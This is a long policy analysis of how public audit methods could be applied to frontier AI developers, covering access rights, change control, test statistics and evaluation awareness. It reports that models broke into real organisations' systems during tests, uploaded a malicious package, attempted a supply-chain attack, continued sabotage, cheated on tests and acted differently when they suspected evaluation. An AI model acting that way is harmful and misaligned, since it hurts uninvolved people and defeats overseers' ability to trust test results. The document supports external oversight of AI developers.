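The technical documentation required by the AI Act includes much of the life-cycle information that the audit frameworks cover, such as the training process, the data, and the tests and their results. Some audit questions apply unchanged, such as whether the developers kept test data separate from training data. But a frontier model has no single purpose to judge the records against. The records have to cover known dangers and limits instead, and an auditor has to ask how the developer decided which dangers to look for.

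The AI Act requires adequate security for models with systemic risk, and a California law requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Neither law requires companies to routinely show outsiders their access logs.

The method also needs one change because some users are now AI models. In one of its published risk reports, Anthropic considers a model that has powerful access inside an organisation and uses it to exploit or tamper with the organisation's systems. A list of staff who can change the code would not include such a model. An auditor should ask which accounts AI agents can use, what the agents can alter, and whether their access ends when their tasks do. The last check is equivalent to looking for former employees' accounts that still work.

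**Change control.** Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its Claude Mythos Preview model, includes a dated list of corrections. Three days after publication, the company clarified that red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had tested one key component of its monitoring system, not all of it. Readers of the first edition might have trusted the monitoring too much, and the list shows when the text was corrected. The list covers changes to the document, but an auditor would want a similar record of changes to the model, with test results from before and after each retraining.

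A developer's safety rules need change control as well. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its model development for two weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had decided that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which committed it to pausing at that level of risk. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the policy, most of which dated from 2023. There may be good reasons for the rewrite, since the risks it covered were hypothetical when it was written and have since become real. An auditor would judge the pause against the text in force at the time, then compare the old and new texts to see whether the company had loosened the commitment once it required a pause.

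California's law helps here because a large developer must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. But the auditor first has to know which document counts. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to show how it meets California's law and the EU code. The framework explains that OpenAI's older policy may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. So a company could break a promise in one document while complying fully with the other.

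### Access, public reports and replies

The Commission's right of access is in some ways stronger than an SAI's. Unlike a UK auditor, the Commission can demand access directly from the developer and fine it for refusing. But this power concerns models on the EU market, so it is less clear whether it covers a model that is never released. California receives summaries, normally every three months, of large developers' assessments of the risks from using their models internally, but SB 53 gives officials no comparable right to test those models.

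Developers publish a good deal, but they write the reports themselves. In INTOSAI's terms this is attestation, except that the law doesn't require an auditor. Some companies have brought one in anyway. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its deployed models might act against their developers' intentions. They judged the risk that this would contribute to a later catastrophe very low but not fully negligible. They released the assessment with an internal review and an independent one by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This is a useful precedent, but the company chose the subject and the reviewer.

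These laws don't require a developer to respond publicly to an outside auditor's findings. Social media companies already have such a duty under the EU's Digital Services Act. The largest platforms, including Google's YouTube and Meta's Facebook, must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. A platform that gets a less than positive report has a month to say how it will act on each recommendation or explain why it won't. It must later publish the audit and its reply.

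| Audit method | Nearest duty on frontier developers | In force? | Does the method transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Notice to the Commission of models with systemic risk | Yes | With changes: add internal models and test environments |
| Named owner | Roles under the EU code; safety team and board review under the accord | Voluntary | Yes |
| Life-cycle records | Technical documentation under the AI Act | Yes | Yes, though there is no single purpose to judge against |
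| Access logs | Security duties in the EU; published security practices in California | Yes, but no routine duty to show logs | With changes: count AI agents as users |
| Change control | New report for a substantially modified model, and notice of changes to the framework, in California | Yes | With changes: cover the company's own safety rules |
| Right of access | The Commission's power to demand documents and evaluate models | Yes | Fails for SAIs; works for a regulator |
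| Public report | The developer's own reports | Yes | With changes: someone independent must write or check it |
| Tracked reply | None; large online platforms have one | No | Fails without a body that can insist on an answer |

### No minister answers for a model

The Dutch MPs who asked about the police's crime forecasts could rely on the Court of Audit's right to the records, a minister's authority over the police, and parliament's power to withdraw its confidence in that minister. None of these legal relationships applies to a frontier developer. Its executives answer to a board and to investors, and a legislature may call them to a hearing but can't dismiss them.

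Public contracts don't fill the gap either, since a laboratory could sell to every UK government department without coming under the national auditor's authority. Some auditors, such as New Zealand's, have wider rights to documents, and the EU treaties let the European Court of Auditors (ECA), the EU's external auditor, request documents from anyone who receives payments from the EU budget. But these powers are tied to public money, and a laboratory's most dangerous work may not involve any.

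An auditor without a legal right of access relies on goodwill. ECA Journal (2026) sought comments from large US and European technology companies for an issue on AI and found it almost impossible to reach a person who would respond, though Microsoft eventually did. The companies were free to ignore this request because it came from a magazine and was not part of an audit, but any SAI that wrote to a frontier laboratory today would be asking on much the same terms.

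Three routes remain. An SAI can audit the public bodies that supervise developers, or it can audit what the government buys from developers. Legislators can also create a new auditor for developers with the features that make SAIs effective.

### Auditing the supervisors

The Commission's office for AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are public bodies, so SAIs can already audit them without new laws. The ECA could ask how many developers the Commission has asked for documents, how many models it has evaluated, how long that took, and what it did with each incident report. California's State Auditor could put similar questions to the Office of Emergency Services. *Trust but Verify* lists how incident information is sorted as one of the choices California has to get right from the start. An auditor could check this by following twenty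 reports from arrival to decision.

An audit would naturally start with staffing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) assesses a proposed framework that would give CAISI a role before models are released, and argues that such a requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity. The requirement will mean little if CAISI can't keep pace with every frontier release. An SAI is well placed to check whether CAISI is keeping pace, because it can see the staff lists and relevant dates.

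The audits published so far have looked at related subjects. An ECA audit of EU policy on AI called for stronger governance and more focused investment, and the ECA Journal describes its findings as still highly relevant two years later. That audit came before the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Another ECA audit examined the Commission's support for European microchips. The parallel audit by EUROSAI's members examined whether countries had strategies and guidelines, not whether anyone was checking developers.

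The auditor sees the developer through the regulator's files, so it can report that the regulator never tested a model but can't say whether the model is dangerous. Such a finding would still put pressure on those who have to answer to a legislature. The US Secretary of Commerce can face questions in Congress about CAISI's work, and the European Commission has to explain itself to the European Parliament.

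### Auditing governments as customers

Several SAIs already count their governments' generative AI systems, so they know where to find them. The next step would be to audit one the way the Dutch court audited the passport-photo software, starting with the contract.

Suppose a ministry builds a chatbot for benefit claimants on top of a frontier model. The AI Act entitles those who build a system on a general-purpose model to documentation about the model's capabilities and limits. Without access to the developer, an auditor can ask whether the ministry obtained this documentation, whether anyone read it, and whether the ministry's own tests covered the weak points it mentions.

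The contract then determines what else the auditor can see. Ministries could require these terms:

- notice before the developer replaces or retrains the model, with time for the ministry to repeat its tests
- prompt notice of any incident that affects the model, including incidents during the developer's own testing
- the right to pass the developer's safety documents to the national auditor

The Dutch passport-photo office obtained a version of the first term after its audit. A small ministry may not get that from a company that sells one model to millions of customers, so a central purchasing body would have a better chance. Even then, the method covers only the government's use of the model. It would probably not cover the risks that worry legislators most, such as a model helping someone build a weapon, because that would not happen through a ministry's chatbot.

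### Proposals for a new auditor

The best-known proposal for auditing frontier developers comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) summarizes the idea as not letting AI companies evaluate themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as a third party's rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on "deep, secure access to non-public ...".

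This definition combines INTOSAI's two types of engagement, since verifying claims is attestation and evaluating practices against a standard is direct reporting. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* also proposes levels of assurance that run from limited to very high and rise with the auditor's access. SAIs similarly distinguish limited from reasonable assurance. Tying the level to access has the added benefit that a company that restricts its auditor can only get a low grade, which readers can see.

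In *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), Brundage argues for auditing the organisation instead of each model. SAIs already work this way, and it suits the AI industry because a developer may release several models between two audits. But a developer with good controls can still have models that give wrong answers, so an audit of the organisation has to include some tests of its models.

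Several proposals in Congress would create a new kind of auditor. In the Great American AI Act, private "independent verification organisations" would audit large developers twice a year under CAISI's supervision. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also rely on independent verifiers. The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any deployment, including internal use. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider SAFE the strongest of the three current bills. Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could block a release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if that happened in January 2027, they wouldn't apply until July 2028. The same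 article describes FRONTIER as having no binding federal safety standards, so its auditors could check whether a company keeps its promises but would have no agreed criteria for judging whether those promises are good enough.

Celeste Maloy, the Republican among SAFE's three sponsors, describes the bill as bringing in "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). But evaluators who work in a company for years may come to share its views. SAIs face the same risk with ministries and can reduce it by rotating staff and having colleagues who were not on site review the findings.

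Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor. Stan notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. A draft bill that Anthropic has shown to legislators takes a similar approach. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the laboratories could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the results. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk of a listed kind within 72 hours of completing an assessment.

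The rule on fees is necessary but too weak. It prevents a company from paying a bonus for a clean report, but the company can still hire a different auditor the next year. That risk matters more for frontier AI audits than for ordinary accounting because there are so few clients. An audit firm with two of the six signatories as clients would lose perhaps half of its income from these audits if one of them left.

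The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, so that safety claims no longer rest on tests by the company or by vendors it selects. This is closer to the financial independence that the Lima Declaration asks for. Developers could still pay through a levy, provided they had no say in who audits them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other civil society groups signed a letter to Senate leaders asking that audits be mandatory and independent. Without the clearinghouse or something like it, a mandate would not make the audits independent.

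Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that works on AI governance, argues that rules fixed in law can't keep up with the technology, but that a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real outcomes can (supporters' statements for the FRONTIER Act, Capitol Releases). He is right that legislation is slow, but verifiers compete for the companies' business, while the public would suffer the harm. The precedent from social media is discouraging. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) studied the audit rules for large platforms in the EU and the UK. They warn that traditional audit firms could standardise the work until little of its ambition remains, or weaken it through subcontracting and tight deadlines.

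The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing, because there are only about five frontier laboratories. That seems the better argument. The main worry is political, because an agency under a minister or a cabinet secretary, unlike an SAI, has to follow the government's line. A public auditor for developers would therefore need the legal protections that SAIs have, including security of office for its head and the right to publish.

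Until audits are mandatory, customers and insurers might insist on them, according to The Decoder's report on AVERI's launch. A bank has good reason to ask whether a model will leak its data, but much less reason to pay for an audit of the risks a model poses to others. The Decoder also reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. The donors may sincerely want scrutiny, but AVERI should publish who gave how much, as it would expect any auditor to do.

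Developers have reason to withhold information that could help competitors or people who want to misuse a model, but neither risk justifies keeping auditors out. The Netherlands Court of Audit may read confidential government papers and still publishes its findings. Anthropic already gives some outside reviewers the redacted parts of its risk report and asks them whether the redactions are justified. In California, a developer that redacts a published document must keep the full text for five years, so an auditor with a right of access could inspect it. Auditors should read the material on the company's premises, because copies held elsewhere would be a target for thieves. They should then publish their conclusions without the confidential details.

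The objection about cost is weaker than the one about skills. LawAI notes that the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI. If CAISI spent a quarter of that on five laboratories, each would get $5 million of scrutiny a year, several times the cost of the audit of the Australian tax office's AI.

EUROSAI's members already report a shortage of AI experts, and AI laboratories are competing for the same people. But much of the work in auditing an organisation is ordinary, such as reading contracts, comparing lists and asking who approved a change. Teams could combine auditors who do this well with a few machine learning specialists, as the Netherlands Court of Audit recommends for algorithms.

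### What an auditor would have asked Anthropic

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had compromised the systems of three real organisations during tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, a basic test of hacking skill, with Irregular, an outside testing partner. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the test environment connected to the internet. It found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

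The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later, much larger search brought the number of cases to four, all in tests built by the same partner. The environment had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet. One uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of code, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected.

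By the standards of most industries this is a candid account. It also comes entirely from the company. An outside auditor would have asked for evidence that could contradict it:

- **The agreement with the testing partner.** Who had to cut the internet connection, and who had to confirm it? If the contract is silent, the cause is the same as in the Dutch cases of outsourced algorithms.
- **A list of all test environments.** The company would have to include those that other partners run, and say when someone last checked each one for outside connections.
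- **Network logs.** A transcript records what the model did in a session. Logs of traffic leaving the environment are a separate source, so an auditor could look for connections that no flagged transcript explains.
- **Dates.** The auditor would want to know when each incident happened, when someone noticed it, and when the affected organisation heard. Anthropic looked only after a competitor's disclosure, which suggests that its routine monitoring had not caught these incidents.
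- **The reason the number rose.** The first search may have covered too few runs or failed to recognise the fourth case, or the case may have come later. Each would call for a different remedy.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the company's remedies. A new classifier detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched transcripts of recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken out of Anthropic's own sandbox, the closed environment it uses for tests, to reach systems it shouldn't. It did find that models had used various faults in how staff had set up the sandbox. An auditor would notice that this reassurance covers only tests inside Anthropic's own sandbox tooling, while the four known incidents happened in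 environments that a partner had built.

To check the search itself, an auditor could write 100 fake transcripts of models reaching the internet in different ways, hide them among the real ones and run the search again. If the search flagged all 100, it would probably miss fewer than 3% of incidents of those kinds. It could still miss kinds that nobody had thought to fake, which is another reason to compare the results with the network logs. Reading a random sample wouldn't be enough. If 3,000 transcripts showed no incident, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand contained one, but that would still allow for about 480,000 incidents among 481 million transcripts.

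Nobody in the United States could have compelled Anthropic to hand over the evidence on this list. California's law might not have required a report. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the state laws tie most critical safety incidents to actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, and an attack on a website may cause none of these. The Commission could ask about the models that Anthropic sells in Europe, but one of the models involved was an internal research model that the company didn't intend to release.

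In October, a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this incident prompted the first action of the White House's AI task force. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force then told laboratories to report incidents. A duty to report gives an auditor a starting point, but the company still decides what it has found, and it will have nothing to report if it doesn't search its transcripts.

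## Applying testing methods to frontier models

OxRec, the Dutch formula for predicting reoffending, was easy to test. It had one purpose, and the published formula defined the software's correct output for every possible client. The software's faults stayed the same for years, the developers had past cases to check the formula against, and the software calculated the same score whether an inspector or a probation officer used it.

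Most audit tests of algorithms rely on five conditions: a fixed purpose, known right answers, a stable system, records of past cases, and a system that behaves the same way when tested. Frontier models meet none of them fully. Several of the auditors' methods still work on these models, but finding no problems is much weaker evidence than it would be for OxRec.

### Who tests frontier models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, publishes some of the most detailed independent results. In its first two years it studied more than 30 frontier systems in areas such as cyber security, chemistry and biology. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI tests leading systems before and after release. SAIs have mostly audited algorithms already in use, so they have little experience of testing a system before release.

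When a developer releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document about the tests it ran on the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, how far it could speed up AI research, how well it can hack, how it handles harmful requests, and whether it might act against its developer's intentions. On the last point, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It had become less certain after its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises that nobody had designed to test how the models would behave.

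METR, which also reviews developers' risk reports, is best known for a measure called the time horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines it as the time people need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. For example, a model that completes half of the tasks that take skilled people about four hours has a time horizon of about four hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

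### A capability test and a behaviour test

Capability tests measure what a model can do. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* contrasts them with alignment evaluations, which have to determine whether a model will misbehave. Testers of government algorithms rarely need this distinction, because a formula does what its code specifies.

AISI's hardest test of hacking ability is Zero Energy, a simulated company network for models to attack (a cyber range). According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), its designers gave it stronger security than the range they used in April 2026 and did not plant a way in. The models worked without human help and with their cyber safeguards switched off. They faced no active defenders, and a set-up error gave them extra access at the start.

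Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the missing run to an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed in every run.

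Twelve runs were enough for this question, because a model that succeeded only three times in four would have about a 3% chance of 12 successes in a row. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence, since a model can also fail because its testers gave it poor tools or instructions. The successes also do not show what an ordinary customer could do with the products OpenAI sells, which have safeguards.

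In one behaviour test, AISI examined whether Claude models would sabotage their assigned work. The testers watched for unprompted sabotage, and they also put models into tasks where sabotage was already under way to see whether they would continue it. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. Mythos Preview was also significantly more likely to produce misleading output, judged against its own written reasoning.

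An auditor would want to know how many runs produced these percentages. With 100 runs per model, chance could easily explain the gap between 7% and 3%, but with 1,000 it would be unlikely to. AISI also urged caution because it had tested a limited number of scenarios and the models might have recognised that they were being evaluated.

### Purpose, right answers, stability and records

Since a frontier model has no single purpose, its developer has to choose which uses and dangers to test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that it has looked for the right dangers. Tests can't confirm that claim, because nobody can check every possible danger the way the Dutch inspectors checked every combination of answers.

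Some tasks have right answers, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, and METR can time people on the same task. Other work has to be judged by someone. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored them and considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An auditor can still use such results, but would have to check how the graders reached their scores and whether they agreed with each other.

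The thresholds for dangerous capabilities depend on judgement too. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an exercise in which graders rated reports by expert teams that had used Claude Mythos 5.2. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier Claude model. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached its higher threshold for biological risk, but complained that nobody outside could tell what number would have reached it. By contrast, the Netherlands Court of Audit published its criteria first, so a ministry knew in advance what would count as a failure. An auditor has much less to check when a developer gathers the results before deciding whether they meet a threshold.

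A model may reach a correct answer by cheating, and AISI has caught models cheating in its capability tests. When testers asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview about it afterwards, each sometimes called its action acceptable and sometimes unacceptable, so the models' own accounts can't settle whether a pass was genuine. An auditor who wants to rely on a score has to examine how the model got it.

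The assumption that a system is stable fails most quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a November 2025 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and two models then substantially exceeded both trends. A report on GPT-5.6 Sol's failure in Zero Energy would have been a poor guide to GPT-6 Astra. A generative model's output also varies between runs, so even a test of a single version has to repeat each case.

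Records of past cases are scarce for the dangers that worry people most. The UK benefits department could train its model on old claims because caseworkers had already investigated thousands of them. No comparable record exists of AI systems that helped cause a catastrophe. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) notes that auditors generally assume a knowledge base of documented risks, which is hard to obtain even for ordinary machine learning. It suggests listing the risks at each step of a system's life instead, so that lessons carry over between projects. Such a list helps auditors think of what could go wrong, but doesn't show how often it does.

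### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be under test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness that the model puts into words from awareness that can only be detected in its internals. A model is evaluation-invariant if it behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. OxRec was automatically evaluation-invariant because it could not tell who was using it.

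AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

The 96% doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases, just as a person who wonders whether a caller is a mystery shopper may still give the same service. Anthropic's measure is closer to what an auditor needs to know. Its researchers used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scored each test transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant the awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. As cheema reports, 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared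 with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

According to cheema, the system card gives little or no estimate of how far awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because the company is in a better position than anyone to find out. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers reduced the behaviour linked to awareness by altering a model's internal activity. A developer could run the same scenarios with and without such a change and publish the difference.

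A model's awareness of being tested can make it look worse than it is, as well as better, because a model that believes nothing is real may do harm it would otherwise avoid. In July 2026, during a hacking evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install, against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this.

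The investigators advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. One reason is that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when they asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The advice is sensible for auditors too, since a model could also wrongly conclude in real use that it is in a simulation.

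Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Anthropic's later models attempted fewer unsanctioned actions in the same investigation, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not say with confidence whether the models had improved or had become better at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. Financial auditors have an established practice of disclaiming an opinion when they can't get enough evidence, so readers know not to take the accounts on trust. A testing body that disclaims an opinion when its evidence is inadequate is more useful than one that publishes a reassuring percentage.

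### What a clean test can prove

Opus 4.7 never continued the sabotage in AISI's test. How reassuring that result is depends on how many chances the model had to fail.

Suppose a model fails at a true rate of p, and an auditor runs n independent tests. The chance that all of them come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, the auditor sets this chance at 5%:

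(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If n independent tests produce no failures, the upper limit p on the failure rate at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 at this confidence level, the auditor needs about 300,000 tests with no failures.

A rate of 1 in 100,000 is not particularly strict, since a model given 10 million tasks a day would still fail 100 times a day. A public auditor could afford 300,000 tests on short questions, but not on long tasks. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy was $168, so 300,000 runs at that price would cost about $50 million. If a single test fails, the limit becomes roughly 4.7/n, and the auditor needs about 474,000 tests to support the same claim.

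Test runs can easily fail to be independent. An auditor might write 300 scenarios and run each one 1,000 times. That makes 300,000 runs, but if failures depend mainly on the scenario, the auditor has tested only 300 kinds of situation. Every run could pass even if 1% of possible situations reliably cause a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and evaluation awareness undermines this assumption. In the worst case, a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If such a model suspects a test in 96% of runs, only the other 4%, or 12,000 of the 300,000 clean tests, are informative, and the limit rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. The auditor would need 7.5 million clean tests to support the original claim. If the model suspected a test every time, no number of clean tests would support it.

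Real models probably fall somewhere between this worst case and behaving the same whether or not they suspect a test, but the published evidence doesn't show where. An auditor who reports "no failures in 300,000 tests" should therefore also report how often the model suspected a test and what is known about how that suspicion affects its behavior.

### Methods that still work

Reperformance is possible whenever testers release their data. Fithian used a more flexible statistical model to recalculate METR's time horizons from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The new model showed that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. An increase in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

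ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, questioned a different part of the calculation, the time each task takes a human. METR averages the successful human attempts and treats the result as exact. Counting the failed attempts as well raised the time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 10 hours could be about 4 or 23. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's chart is therefore more reliable for how fast time horizons grow than for how long they are. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the results, and ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data to check this.

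An auditor could do the same with a system card, given the developer's transcripts and scoring code. AISI makes this easier by publishing some of its evaluation software. Without the transcripts, the auditor can only check the card's arithmetic.

Fresh test cases matter even more for frontier models than for fraud models. A frontier model may have seen public tests during training, so auditors need unpublished questions. Test cases should also reflect real use. RealityTest, an AISI benchmark, checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. It is based on how real users ask this question, in five languages and in both text and speech. Realistic cases should also make a model less likely to recognise that it is being tested.

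Auditors who write their own tests can look for problems that the developers missed. Benbouzid and colleagues recommend this where the developers lack testing experience, but warn that it makes audits harder to compare. An auditor could reduce this problem by reusing the same secret core of questions in every audit and replacing the rest each time.

The auditor also has to test what people use, which may differ a good deal from the underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model. Fable has strong safeguards on cyber security and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. When the company launched version 5 of the pair in June, Fable's safeguards passed some queries to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts this at less than 5% of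 sessions on average. But Anthropic also reported that on hacking tests Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8.

Both results are correct. The Mythos score shows what someone could do if they stole the model or got round its safeguards, and the Fable score is closer to what a member of the public would experience. An auditor who quotes one for the other purpose will mislead readers. Safeguards can also affect tasks they aren't meant for. The blogger paddo (2026) notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that version 5.1 of Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of work on a computer's command line, because its cyber safeguards reacted to tasks that involved no hacking. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of the safeguards went through the fallback model, so a test of Mythos alone would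 have missed those attacks.

Public bodies add more layers. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh use a hypothetical workplace chatbot for mental health support to show how layers combine. An employee types that they feel overwhelmed. A database supplies their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the situation as a crisis. The chatbot then responds as if to a crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about a moment of stress. Each component may have passed its own test, so they recommend auditing both the components and their combined effects. The Australian and Dutch audits had similar trouble with suppliers, but a chatbot built on a frontier model may involve more suppliers, and an AI agent can choose its tools while it runs.

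Retesting after changes is a familiar control, and it is more urgent for frontier models. Anthropic released Fable and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, version 5.1 on 1 September and version 5.2 on 9 November. The EUROSAI parallel audit took 19 months, so a full audit of each version is not feasible. But an auditor could rerun a fixed set of tests within days of each release and investigate only where the results had changed. An auditor could do the same when a developer changes a model's safeguards but not the model itself.

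Live monitoring also carries over to frontier models. The newest audit catalogue, which the National Audit Office and its partners drew up for government systems, already has a stage for it. Auditors can expect a developer to show the same kind of evidence, such as who receives an alert and what they did about it. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening.

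Logs can supply some of the missing records of past cases if the auditor is careful about which transcripts to count. Anthropic's two searches for break-ins found rates of 1 in 47,000 transcripts and 1 in 120 million. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search covered only cyber tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, while the second covered many kinds of transcripts, most of which probably gave a model little or no opportunity to break into anything. An auditor would want the rate of incidents per run with a live connection, which neither search provides.

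Bias tests work almost unchanged if a public body uses the model for one fixed purpose. For example, the answers of a chatbot that handles questions about benefits can be checked against the benefit rules. An auditor could take several hundred real enquiries and send each in two versions that differ only in the claimant's name or nationality. Staff who know the rules would then mark the answers without seeing which version they came from. The auditor should send every version several times, and the choice of fairness measure and sample size matters as it did for fraud models. The same test on the general-purpose model would show much less, because it would have to represent every use of the model.

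### How much access an auditor needs

Anyone with an account can question a frontier model, but auditors and developers disagree about how much more access an outsider needs. Benbouzid and colleagues distinguish evidence that a developer discloses, which the auditor has to trust, from evidence that the auditor gets by experimenting on the system. Depending on their access to a frontier model, auditors can get anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the second kind of evidence.

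| Access | What an auditor could establish | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public product | Wrong answers, and unequal treatment in a fixed use | What the model can do without its safeguards |
| Queries with safeguards switched off | The model's full abilities, as in Zero Energy | Whether it cheated or suspected a test |
| Written reasoning and full transcripts | Cheating, and suspicions that the model put into words | Awareness that the model did not write down |
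| Weights and internal activity | Signs of unspoken awareness | Whether the training data included the test questions |
| Training data and development records | Contaminated tests and sources of bias | Changes made by the customer's own software |
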